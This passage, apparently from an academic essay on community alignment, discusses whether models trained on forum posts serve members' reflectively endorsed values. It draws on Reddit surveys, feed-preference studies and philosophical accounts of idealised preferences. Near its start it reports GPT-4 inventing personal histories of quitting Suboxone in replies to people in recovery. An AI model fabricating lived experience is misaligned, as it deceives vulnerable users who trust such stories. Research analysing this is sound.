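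Answers that followed the norms had more revealing problems. GPT-4 falsely told one person that it had been through "the process of quitting subs" (Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction). In another answer it claimed to have started on a dose of 2 mg, said this had been a bit high, and recommended a lower one. These invented histories are alarming, even though the 30% figure for lived experience probably includes some false positives, because the judging model sometimes counted phrases such as "I completely understand your frustration".

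Members upvote recovery stories assuming they are true. A sentence that is generous coming from a person in recovery can be a lie when a model writes it. A model could not learn this from the text or its votes, and under DGRO an invented recovery story could score well because it resembles real ones.

Other norms also meant something different when GPT-4 followed them. People in these subreddits sometimes call each other "addicts" as a joke between equals, but the experts considered the word stigmatising in an AI's answer. GPT-4 validated one person's wish to stop taking medication but didn't mention the risks. It also sometimes followed the rules against giving directions when the person appeared to need urgent medical attention.

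The study tested only single replies from one model, which is now old. The experts who identified these problems had clinical experience and knew online health communities well, but they did not represent the members. Mittal and colleagues propose that future studies include moderators and people who seek help in these subreddits.

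## What do members say when they are asked?

Mittal and colleagues consulted experts who could judge whether an answer was safe for someone recovering from opioid use, but not whether people in those subreddits would want it. Other researchers have asked social media users themselves this kind of question. A few have also built something from the answers and had the same people judge it.

### What Reddit members want from their subreddits

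*What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. It built on a smaller study, *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2021), in which 212 people described in their own words what they valued in their communities. Their answers yielded 29 values in nine categories. For the larger survey, the researchers dropped technical features, which members and moderators can't change, and split some of the other categories, so the new list also has nine entries.

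| Value | What respondents rated |
|---|---|
| Quality | How good the content is |
| Variety | How varied the content is |
| Diversity | How diverse the people are |
| Trust | Whether the people and the information are trustworthy |
| Engagement | How much members engage with each other |
| Inclusion | Whether members feel included and able to contribute |
| Size | How large the community is |
| Democracy | How much say members have in moderators' decisions |
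| Safety | Whether the community is free of offensive or harassing behaviour |

Each respondent named up to three subreddits they considered themselves members of. They rated each subreddit on nine values using an 11-point scale, said whether it should focus on each value more or less, and ranked the values by importance. The researchers also asked how often people lurked. They recruited respondents through advertisements on Reddit, private messages and a subreddit for survey-takers, and wrote to moderators separately.

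On average, members considered quality the most important value and size and democracy the least important. But their priorities depended heavily on the kind of subreddit. Members of news communities rated trust 2.62 points higher in importance than members of meme communities did, on an eight-point scale. Members of communities for particular groups of people, such as r/teenagers, rated inclusion 1.21 points higher than members of communities for sharing pictures and video. Members of subreddits with more than 50,000 contributors wanted safety to improve about twice as strongly as members of those with fewer than 1,500, perhaps because they also felt less safe.

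A developer could not do much with these answers alone. On the runners' forum, a member who loves the joke about entry fees and one who is sick of it could both rank quality first. GPT-4o named humour as a reason for upvotes in almost every subreddit. Humour is not one of the nine values, but some members presumably count a good joke as good content.

The sample is large, but it also has few respondents in many communities. Weld and colleagues report that safety was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176. Only 404 subreddits had at least three respondents, so many of the communities in those counts probably had one or two. When a subreddit has a single respondent, that person's ranking becomes the community's. The researchers found that averages stabilize at about 15 responses and write that they excluded subreddits with fewer, but they can hardly have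 applied that rule to these counts.

### Disagreement within a subreddit

Weld and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between each member's answer and the average for that member's subreddit. Members disagreed most about how safe their communities currently were. Their safety ratings were typically 2.67 points from the average, compared with 1.81 points for the other values. They disagreed less about whether their communities should do more for safety.

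Suppose ten members of the runners' forum rate its safety. Nine give it a 9, and one, whom the others mocked for dropping out of a race, gives it a 1. The average is 8.2, and a developer who saw only that number would conclude that the forum's tone was fine. Weld and colleagues think it likely that people who rate safety low have often had bad experiences, so they warn against governing a community by its majority. They had no data on past abuse, which they say are hard to gather and ethically fraught.

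People who had joined Reddit within the past year rated their communities 0.55 to 0.74 points higher for quality, variety, trustworthiness and diversity than people who had been there at least five years. Weld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that subreddits generally welcome new members well. However, they acknowledge that they surveyed only people who called themselves members, so anyone who disliked a community and left would not have answered.

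Moderators differed most noticeably from other members over democracy. They rated their communities as less democratic than other members did (5.57 against 6.51 on the 11-point scale) and cared less about democracy. They ranked it 7.22 on average among nine values, where 9 is the least important, while other members of the same subreddits ranked it 5.84. Moderators cared more than other members about safety and about members engaging with one another.

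The abstract overstates the difference when it says that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do. That percentage compares the average change each group wanted, 0.15 for moderators and 0.35 for everyone else. If the researchers scored "less", "about right" and "more" as −1, 0 and 1, which seems likely, both groups wanted slightly more democracy on average, though moderators wanted it less strongly. Still, 2.15 times as many moderators as other members wanted less democracy, and moderators would have to grant any increase.

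In a survey by Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2024), moderators most often wanted to encourage prosocial behaviour. According to Goyal and colleagues, many of those moderators also deliberately rewarded what they liked. Later related research found moderators using upvotes to do this. If this is common, vote counts on Reddit partly reflect what moderators are trying to promote, so they are a less direct measure of what other members enjoy.

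Since surveys are slow and expensive, Weld and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the answers from public data. The model used 14 features, such as a subreddit's age and size, to distinguish communities in the top quarter on some value from those in the bottom quarter. Given one community from each group, it would rank them correctly about two times in three (0.667, where guessing gives 0.5). Adding dozens more features did not help much. This suggests that a developer can't replace the survey with a subreddit's statistics. It isn't a test of imitation, because the model did not learn from the wording of posts the way a fine-tuned language model would.

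### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

Weld and colleagues asked people what they valued but did not compare the answers with how those people behaved. Earlier research on social media often found a gap between the two. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Smitha Milli and others as part of the evidence that people engage with emotionally charged posts they don't consciously value. Kim and colleagues studied how 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 made sense of that gap.

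Participants first spent one minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. Half of the posts came from sources the researchers classed as low quality because they were unreliable, conspiratorial or extremely partisan. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the kinds of post they would want in an ideal news feed. The researchers used the reactions to measure revealed preferences and the coins to measure stated preferences.

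As a group, the 20 participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not react to them more often. This was close to guaranteed, because Kim and colleagues kept only people who showed a gap. They found a gap in 34 people and excluded only four for not having one. That is weak evidence that nearly everybody has such a gap, because the definition was generous. A participant qualified by reacting to a low-quality post and then giving that type one coin or none. Ten coins spread as evenly as possible over eight posts leave six of them with one coin each, so somebody with no preference could easily have qualified.

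In the more informative part, an hour-long interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative), said what values should guide that user's feed, and then built the feed from 15 posts. Participants then compared their feed with the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook.

The feeds that participants built resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put reliable sources near the top, and most found their own feeds more satisfying. One called the engagement ranking a "war zone". Eleven of the 20 talked about accuracy or trustworthiness, and only five about entertainment. Their feeds also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. This counts against the fear that people will ask only for views they already hold, though the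 researchers had chosen the 15 posts to cover both sides, so a one-sided feed would have taken some effort.

Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two of them decided to think like a social media company and keep people on the site. The other two, like most participants, said they wanted an educational, trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news sources were reliable and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. The runners could likewise sincerely ask for accurate advice about injuries and still be unable to pick it out of a thread.

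The comparison favoured the hand-built feed. Participants had just spent much of an hour making it, and the other feed was not personalised, so it was a weak stand-in for what a real platform would show them.

### Interviews instead of descriptions

People may also fail to say what they want because they don't think of everything that matters. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this an articulation gap. Someone who asks for funny posts might not consider how much sarcasm they can stand until they see too much of it. The researchers tried to close the gap by having OpenAI's GPT-5 interview people, and tested this on 400 American users of Twitter/X.

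Every participant began by writing a short description of a feed they would like. A random half then had the interview, which turned their answers into a working feed as follows:

1. The interviewer asked what the feed was for, which topics it should include, and what qualities its posts should have, one question at a time and with examples.
2. After each answer, the participant marked that preference as mild, ordinary or essential.
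3. The model combined the answers into a written specification, which the participant could correct. It described the best kinds of post, the tolerable ones, and those to leave out.
4. The model went through 10,000 to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and discarded the irrelevant ones.
5. It scored the remaining posts against the specification, and the highest-scoring ones became the feed.

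In their first description, one participant asked only for unbiased, well-sourced news. The specification after the interview called for a focus on the United States, brief context and a link to the source, and it penalised alarmist phrasing and posts that urged readers to lobby politicians.

The other half of the participants had no interviewer. They read a short list of things to consider, such as the purpose of the feed and what to avoid, and wrote a second description. Everyone then compared the top 20 posts from their first description with the top 20 from their second attempt, side by side and in random order.

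| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with a list of considerations | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% for the feed based on their first description. Those who instead wrote a second description saw no significant improvement, so longer instructions do not seem to be enough. Many of them changed so little that they could hardly tell their two feeds apart.

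These gains are modest, and participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had spent time on the interview. The study is still unusual among those discussed so far because the people whose preferences the system was supposed to serve judged its output themselves. Chu and colleagues, Lin and Wei, and Gerard and Volkova all relied on annotators, experts or language models.

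#### Where the short description won

Almost three in ten people who had the interview preferred the feed based on the few sentences they wrote originally. Some found the new feed repetitive. In other cases, the specification had become so strict that few posts could meet it, and the model filled the feed with poor ones. A fan who had asked for Star Wars content both times got more of it from the short description.

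An earlier version of the interview did worse. Participants had no overall preference for its feeds, though those who had been interviewed tended to feel more strongly in both directions. One of them had written that they wanted positive posts that would help them grow and learn, but the interview drifted towards fashion and produced 170 words about it, including the inner workings of high-fashion workshops. The participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive.

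Popowski and colleagues point out that participants had approved the details the interview added, so these were probably not false. The specification didn't record which preferences mattered most. A short description indicates this by accident, since people tend to write down the main thing and leave out the rest. The researchers added the importance ratings in step 2 to address the missing priorities, but they still name priorities as one of the system's major weaknesses.

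Participants who had been interviewed also rated the feed based on their first description lower than participants in the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions had made them think more deeply about what they wanted to see. If that is right, some people who say they are satisfied with a system would be less satisfied after answering detailed questions about what they want.

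### From one person's feed to a community's assistant

A developer could use the same method to build a chatbot for the runners' forum. The interviewer would ask members what the chatbot is for, which questions it should answer, and how it should answer them. A language model would write up the result in a document, and the chatbot would follow that document whatever the forum's posts sound like.

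An interview might have prevented the worst outcome of the forum's poll, a plan for running on a possible stress fracture. If the interviewer knew enough about running injuries to ask, "What if the pain might be a broken bone?", most members would probably make an exception. Otherwise, the interview would produce a longer document that still lacked that exception.

The harder problem is that the participants in the feed study each designed something for themselves, so if one of them liked snark, nobody else had to read it. An assistant that serves a forum gives everybody the same kind of answer, so somebody has to decide what to do when 60 members mark plain speaking as essential and 15 mark gentleness. A majority vote would favour the 60, which is how a community ends up ignoring the few members who feel unsafe. The developer could instead let each member adjust the assistant, much as participants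 in the study by Kim and colleagues proposed sliders and a choice of algorithms for their feeds. That works for tone but less well for medical advice, where an answer one member asked for can hurt another who follows it.

Popowski and colleagues also found that their system couldn't handle wishes about a feed as a whole, such as a balance between types of post, because it scored each post separately. Forum members have such wishes too. Someone may enjoy the entry-fee joke once a week but want to leave if it appears under every question, and a specification that grades replies one at a time can't express that preference.

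### Objections to asking

People who know that somebody will read their answers may try to look good. Few study participants will say that they want a news feed full of insults. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this social desirability bias by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" in the coin task and by having people build feeds for a fictional user. The researchers acknowledge that using a fictional user has a drawback. Participants choose what they think somebody else ought to see, and most people are stricter about what is good for others than about what they choose for themselves.

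The objection is also weaker than it first appears. When people answer to look good, their answers still show what they consider good, which bears on the values they would stand by. Such answers are a worse guide to what they will enjoy or click on. The bias is a bigger problem when members share a false idea of what is respectable. For example, runners who privately want gentler advice might tell a researcher that they like it tough, because they believe that real runners do.

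Borenstein and colleagues object that the questionnaires used by Weld and colleagues are limited in size and that their respondents selected themselves. Both criticisms are fair, since people who answer a survey about a subreddit probably care about it more than average, and 2,769 people is a tiny fraction of Reddit's membership. But people also select themselves when they post, and this skews a corpus more than a survey, because the most talkative members appear in the corpus hundreds of times while each survey respondent is counted once. A researcher who runs a survey can at least ask respondents how often they post, compare frequent posters with lurkers, and seek out whichever group is missing.

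Asking can also burden people who are already struggling. Gerard and Volkova built their method around accepted replies partly to avoid making people with eating disorders rank responses to posts about bingeing. Participants in the feed study found their interviews easy, with an average frustration of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 20, but they were talking about sport, recipes and the news, so this is little evidence of how someone in recovery would find an interview about relapse. But if researchers never ask vulnerable members anything, how a model speaks to them will depend on other people's posts and votes. Some questions seem gentler, such as whether a person wants an assistant to mention calories, which they can answer without reading posts about bingeing.

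A less familiar objection to asking members is that people often construct their preferences during the interview. Popowski and colleagues report this, and their participants frequently repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. A good deal of a specification written this way may therefore come from GPT-5 rather than the participant. The researchers recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers. It would also help to have two interviewers question the same person using different examples, then compare the two specifications. Where they differ, the preference probably came from the interviewer.

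Members' answers may also change over time. One of the young adults told Kim and colleagues that people "might be feeling liberal" on some days and something else on others. Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction only once, in the same session that people designed their feeds, and they note that the more specific preferences could be the least stable. They also worry that some people will ask for things that are bad for them, such as a feed that excludes the news or never contradicts them.

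Behaviour is no safer a guide than members' answers. Reactions in a one-minute scroll depend on what catches the eye, and platforms arrange their feeds to catch it. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts that they didn't want. An interviewer who misunderstands an answer can ask a follow-up question, but an algorithm that makes a wrong inference from a like tends to act on it and collect more data that seem to confirm it.

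### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment is to give a community's members two models, one fine-tuned on their posts and one built from what they say they value, and ask which they prefer. None of the studies discussed so far did this. Popowski and colleagues let people compare two feeds, but both were based on stated preferences. Kim and colleagues came closer by comparing stated values with past engagement, but their participants arranged news for a fictional stranger, and the study did not train a model to imitate anyone's writing. Weld and colleagues asked real members about real communities, but used the answers only to build a statistical model that predicts them.

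Without that experiment, the case for asking members rests on indirect evidence. People prefer, by a modest margin, feeds that reflect a careful account of what they want, and they often react to posts they wouldn't choose. It is a reasonable guess that the same would hold for an assistant that answers their questions.

The experiment would not be hard to design. On the runners' forum, a developer could make both versions from the same language model, so that neither had an advantage in general ability. Members would see pairs of replies to real questions without knowing which version wrote which. The sample would need to include lurkers as well as regulars, and preferably some people who had left. It would also need to be fairly large. Popowski and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference in overall preference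 they expected. Many forums would struggle to find that many volunteers.

Members' answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question. Asking "Which reply sounds more like us?" would favour the imitator, but it would properly test fidelity, which studies of imitation have so far left to outsiders to judge. The same members could easily answer differently if asked "Which reply would you want if it were your leg?" If they chose the imitator both times, the worry about copying their discourse would look exaggerated, at least for that forum. If they said one model sounded more like them but wanted advice from the other, a developer would have direct evidence that imitating the community's discourse differs from serving its members' endorsed values.

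## What would members endorse on reflection, and can a community have such values?

If members chose between two such models, a developer would learn what they prefer today, but they might choose differently after learning more or thinking longer. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such reflection involves. Most of these philosophers were trying to define free will or a person's good, but each account implies a test that a developer could try on a forum member.

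### Second thoughts and better-informed selves

Harry Frankfurt (1971) started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire move one to act. *Frankfurt's Theory* gives the example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to know what craving feels like. She wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, so she has a second-order desire without the matching second-order volition.

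Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, though he wants to be moved by his desire not to. The member of the runners' forum who loses his temper in every thread about cyclists may be in the same position. If so, an imitator trained on his posts copies behavior that he disowns. A developer could check by asking him which of his old posts he wishes he had never wanted to write. Or he may be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, in which case he has endorsed none of them.

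This test doesn't require members to learn any new facts. A regular who tells the runner with the sore shin to tape it may be content with his wish to help her without knowing that the bone could be broken.

Peter Railton, whose definition Loeb (1995) quotes, holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's essays, reproduces the thought experiment behind this definition. A person, A, is given complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and the result is called A+. The question is then what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself.

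A version of the runner who knew everything would already know whether her bone was broken, so she wouldn't need a scan. But that version would want the actual runner, who doesn't know, to get one. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls this treating the improved self as an advisor rather than an exemplar.

Richard Brandt's test, also in Loeb's article, keeps only the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for thoroughly correcting desires with facts and logic. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton's account requires the person to have full information, while Brandt's requires only established facts.

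Two further accounts involve other people. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions this raises. In a 1994 book, Michael Smith argued that a state of affairs is desirable only if everyone would come to want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. By this he meant that their beliefs were true and their desires fit together into a general, coherent whole. He also required agreement because one person's desires could meet all the other conditions and still be idiosyncratic.

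The most ambitious account is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would work out what all of humanity would want on reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is to get box B.

None of these tests was written for a forum, but each gives some verdict on the regular who tells people to run through pain.

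| Account | His advice passes if |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | he wants the desire behind it to be the one that moves him |
| Brandt | the desire would survive correction by facts and logic |
| Railton | a fully informed version of him would want him, as he is now, to want to give it |
| Lewis | "we" would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions |
| Smith (1994) | everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would want him to give it |
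| Yudkowsky | he would still want to give it if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished he were, and had grown up farther together with other people |

The advice may well pass Frankfurt's test. It probably fails the other tests when the pain could mean a stress fracture, because they all require him to learn about stress fractures first.

### Is there one informed point of view?

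In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. Rosati (1995) attacks accounts like Railton's, which she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, in two ways. Norlin (1995) sets out both in a review of her article.

Her first objection is that a person may not care what the advisor wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' failings. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary version of herself loves it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. A tactless woman who would like to be kinder therefore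 already has some reason to listen, but one with no such wish is still a difficult case.

The other objection is that the advisor may be impossible. Some choices are between lives that would each make someone a different sort of person, such as a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity to them. Only someone who is already a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left to base a preference on.

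Norlin replies that Rosati shows that this advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require people to know everything about their options. An account that required people to know only as much as they are capable of knowing might avoid these arguments. Rosati herself describes ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

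That is roughly what the runners would get from an evening with the two injured regulars. They can see that nobody should race on a broken leg without imagining every life they might lead. Rosati's second objection would matter more if the members were asking whether to be a forum for serious competitors or for people who jog and chat. Each kind of forum would gradually produce members who liked it, and it isn't clear which members' preferences should count.

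Even modest reflection can lead to different conclusions. If a former champion who won a race on a sore shin spoke before the two injured regulars, the members might end the evening less cautious than if he spoke last. Yudkowsky calls such unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". When there is too much of either, he would have an AI stop or consult its programmers rather than guess. A forum assistant could similarly admit that it can't tell what members would conclude.

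Smith no longer relies on his 1994 answer. He now writes that his account of how reason can criticise people's basic desires was wrong and led to "a dead end", though he still defends a theory of the same general type and hopes to base it on what it is to be an agent. So a developer can't assume that well-informed people would all end up wanting the same things.

### When people learn to want less

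Reflection also starts from wants that a person's circumstances have already formed. Adaptive preferences are ones that people have adjusted, usually without noticing, to what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed them using the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose a woman joined the runners' forum hoping for gentle advice and got only mockery. After a year she says she likes it tough. She means it, and more facts about running injuries won't necessarily change her mind. Frankfurt's test doesn't help much either, because she may have learned both the taste and her approval of it.

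The problem is more serious in eating-disorder communities. Chu and colleagues note that spaces promoting eating disorders also give stigmatised people support, empathy and a sense of belonging. A member who has found these things nowhere else has a strong reason to embrace whatever comes with them. If she says after long thought that she endorses the community's values, she may partly be endorsing the companionship she found there.

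Not every preference with this kind of history should be dismissed. A runner whose knees have given out may take up swimming and come to love it, and that love is real. Everyone's values have causes, including those of doctors and developers. The useful test is whether a preference would survive if the person had a real alternative and knew how the preference had formed. The swimmer would probably still love swimming, but the woman on the forum might change her mind, particularly if she had spent a month in a kinder community. Interviewers can ask about this, but people are poor at imagining options they have never had, so answers from members who also belong to other communities may be more informative.

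### Do those who recover speak for those who have not?

People who have recovered from an eating disorder seem to be the closest real equivalent to ideal advisors, because they have lived both with the illness and without it. If most of them wish that nobody had given them tips on fasting, a developer has some evidence of what current members would endorse on reflection.

The way recovery is defined weakens this evidence, however. *Blurring the Boundaries* defines it as restored physical health, an end to disordered eating behaviours, and restored psychological health. Someone who still prized extreme thinness above everything would hardly meet the last condition. Recovered people therefore agree that thinness isn't worth it partly because those who disagree are unlikely to be counted as recovered. People who recover may also have been more ambivalent from the start than people who stay ill,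 and those who died cannot give their view.

Having lived both with and without an eating disorder isn't enough to give recovered people's views more weight, because people who recover and then relapse have done so too, and may say that the healthy years were the mistake. A better reason is that Rosati's ordinary conditions include freedom from emotional distress, and many people in the middle of an eating disorder are in great distress. This is a reason to doubt their considered judgements whatever they conclude, though it also applies to some recovered people.

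In practice, the people best placed to say what members would endorse, those who have recovered, may also no longer be counted as members. In *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing*, Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues (2012) studied 491 Flickr users and 242,710 of their photographs, and found that pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users mostly interacted with their own side. A member who recovered and began interacting mainly with pro-recovery users could therefore disappear from the retweet clusters that Chu and colleagues treated as the pro-eating-disorder community.

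Training on posts by recovered or recovering people would not solve the problem. *Blurring the Boundaries* analyzes 150 TikTok posts tagged as being about recovery. Some "transformation" videos opened with images of emaciated bodies before turning to recovery, and some jokes made light of symptoms. Recovery posts are still discourse, and the people who posted them might not endorse all of them on reflection.

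Following Railton, it would make sense to ask recovered people what they would want for themselves as they were when ill. They would not necessarily tell their past selves to get well at once. *The Association of Social Media Use and Eating Behaviour*, an interview study of Belgian girls with anorexia, found that recovery involved actively avoiding some content but also guidance and accounts about recovery. An assistant that kept the community's company and sympathy but left out the tips might suit members both while they are ill and after they recover. If current members rejected even that, their wishes would conflict with those of recovered people, and a developer should say so openly instead of describing the result as the members' own view.

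### When reflection leaves harmful values in place

Some members may learn all the facts, think carefully and still endorse something hateful. Yudkowsky gives an example of someone who would instead reject his hateful desire. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

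But a different Fred might not hold that belief about hatred, and reflection would then make him more consistent and possibly more dangerous. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the idea that a person's reasons depend on what a more rational version of that person would advise. She also argues that this model is too closely tied to the person's actual psychology to yield reasons that are independent of it. If that is right, the more rational version of a cruel man may not be kind.

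Smith's requirement of universal agreement would have blocked the hateful value, since some thoughtful people would surely reject it. Yudkowsky protects outsiders by extrapolating the volition of all humankind, so Steve's wish to live counts against Fred's wish to kill him. Neither protection applies when a developer considers only one forum's members. If every member of a board like /pol/ endorsed its contempt for Jews after reflection, an assistant that served those values would be antisemitic, and more deliberately so than one that had merely copied the posts.

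Serving endorsed values therefore can't be a developer's only obligation. Yudkowsky remarks that he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics, and a developer can take the same position. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards for every system also set a limit. Such limits come from outside the community, and it is more honest to admit this than to insist that the members secretly agree with them.

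Values that harm only the person who holds them are a harder case. Suppose an adult has heard from doctors and from people who recovered, is calm, has friends elsewhere, and still places thinness above her health. On Railton's account, this is good for her if her fully informed self would want it for her. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the account. A doctor could say that the illness is bad for her whatever she concludes, appealing to what Gabriel calls a person's interests. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains the appeal of the opposite view, that a person's life must not be judged by ends completely alien to her.

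A forum assistant rarely has to settle that dispute, because it answers many people at once. A tip that one adult has a right to follow will also reach a fourteen-year-old who has never considered any of this. The interests of other members are enough to justify refusing to give the tip, but not trying to argue the woman out of her view whenever she logs on.

### The charge of paternalism

A developer who ignores what members say in favour of what they would supposedly endorse can justify almost anything. Members can't check the claim, and if they object, the developer can say they haven't reflected enough. Paternalists have usually been sure that the people they interfered with would thank them later.

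Yudkowsky, who proposed extrapolating the wishes of the entire human species, takes this danger seriously. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. In his earlier essay, he distinguishes extrapolations by their distance from what a person thinks now. A short one is a conclusion she would readily accept once someone explained it. A medium one would take long education and argument, and a long one would be incomprehensible to her. He thinks people helping a friend should normally stop at the short distance, and accept the friend's view if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

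Yudkowsky wrote that rule for people dealing with people, and he says that machines need different precautions. He doesn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway. But a forum assistant is much weaker than a genie, and its developers are ordinary people with the usual urge to meddle, so his rule for people seems the better guide. The rule also permits more than it may appear to, since most of the runners would agree within a minute that a possible stress fracture changes things, and the developer can check this by telling them about the risk and asking.

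Training an assistant to copy the posts isn't neutral either, because someone chose to do it and it imposes the regulars' habits on the lurkers. An assistant can also depart from a member's stated wishes without restricting her. If it warns the runner about her shin, she is still free to race and is better able to decide whether to.

Refusing to do something for people interferes with them less than steering them towards a goal. Yudkowsky wanted his system to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". On a forum, modest evidence of later regret would justify withholding a dangerous tip, but a campaign to change how members live would need much stronger evidence.

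The rule for friends works least well for people who are too ill to readily accept anything that threatens the illness. Yudkowsky allows exceptions for parents and children, and many people with eating disorders are young. But a chatbot's developer is not their parent and can't see how ill they are. Doctors and families who overrule a patient know her, and are usually accountable for the decision.

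### Majorities that contradict themselves

So far we have considered the values of individual members, but a forum assistant usually needs one policy for everyone. Combining members' views can produce a contradiction that none of them holds.

Suppose 60 members of the runners' forum discuss whether to allow tips on training through pain. All of them think the forum should allow tips if and only if tips help some members and members can tell helpful tips from harmful ones. Twenty regulars believe both conditions hold. Twenty formerly injured runners think that tips help some people but that nobody can tell which are safe. Twenty physiotherapists are confident that they would recognise a helpful tip but have not seen one.

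| Members | Tips help some members | Members can tell helpful tips from harmful ones | Allow tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 regulars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 injured runners | Yes | No | No |
| 20 physiotherapists | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 40 to 20** | **Yes, 40 to 20** | **No, 40 to 20** |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for allowing tips and still forbids tips. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, a name associated with Christian List and Philip Pettit. A developer could truthfully claim to follow the majority either by polling members on the policy and building an assistant that gives no tips, or by polling them on the reasons, drawing the conclusion, and building one that does.

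Counting votes differently doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a rule considers only how many members accept a statement, treats all statements alike and always takes a side. "Tips help some members", "members can tell helpful tips from harmful ones" and "don't allow tips" each have 40 supporters out of 60, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the forum contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, the forum allows tips while denying both claims that would justify allowing them. Requiring a three-quarters majority avoids the contradiction only because it leaves the forum with no view on any of the three.

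In this example, enough evidence might bring the groups together, because whether tips work and whether people can recognise the safe ones are questions of fact. But the same pattern can arise when the premises are moral. Members could agree that tips should be allowed only if adults may take risks with their own bodies and the forum has no special duty to beginners who copy them. Reflective people might divide over those two claims in the same way, even if they knew all the facts.

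So "the community's values" can mean several things. Sometimes nearly every member would endorse the same conclusion, as the runners probably would about a broken leg, and the phrase is harmless. In other cases, a group has a position only because it has adopted a procedure, such as deciding on the reasons first and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Members can endorse a procedure without liking every result. If they haven't adopted one, a developer who chooses a procedure makes part of the decision for them and should at least tell them which procedure it was.

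*Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) considers what defenders of theories like Lewis's should say if people's responses don't converge. In one essay, Yudkowsky proposed weighing conflicting views by strength and clarity as well as number, so that a firm 10% might block a weak and muddled 60%. Later in the essay, he removed these weights from the core of his design, partly because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. An assistant can more simply tell the runner that members disagree about training through pain, give her each group's reasons, and offer its own advice without attributing it to the forum.

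### The members keep changing

Suppose that over the next year 15 of the injured runners leave, and 15 newcomers who agree with the regulars replace them. Now 35 of the 60 participating members want to allow tips, and the majority's views no longer contradict each other. The forum has reversed its policy although nobody has changed their mind. If the assistant is supposed to serve the community's endorsed values, somebody has to decide whether those are the values of last year's members, this year's or next year's.

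Giving the founders a permanent veto would be a poor answer. Yudkowsky points out that much of what people in 2000 took for granted would have horrified Americans in 1800, including some who opposed slavery. Counting only current members is simpler but, much like the survey by Weld and colleagues, it ignores people who left because of how other members treated them.

The assistant can also influence who stays in the community. If it is blunt, people who want gentle advice may leave, and approval among those who remain will rise every year. Its developer could mistake this for evidence that the assistant has learned the community's values. To tell the difference, the developer would have to survey the same people repeatedly, even after they leave.

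## Does reproducing a platform's discourse count as community alignment?

If a developer can't establish what members would endorse, copying their posts can seem like the more honest choice, because the posts exist and anyone can check whether a model resembles them. People who think about this tend to believe that resemblance is alignment, that it is useful evidence within limits, or that it can't determine how a model should treat people.

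### The case for each view

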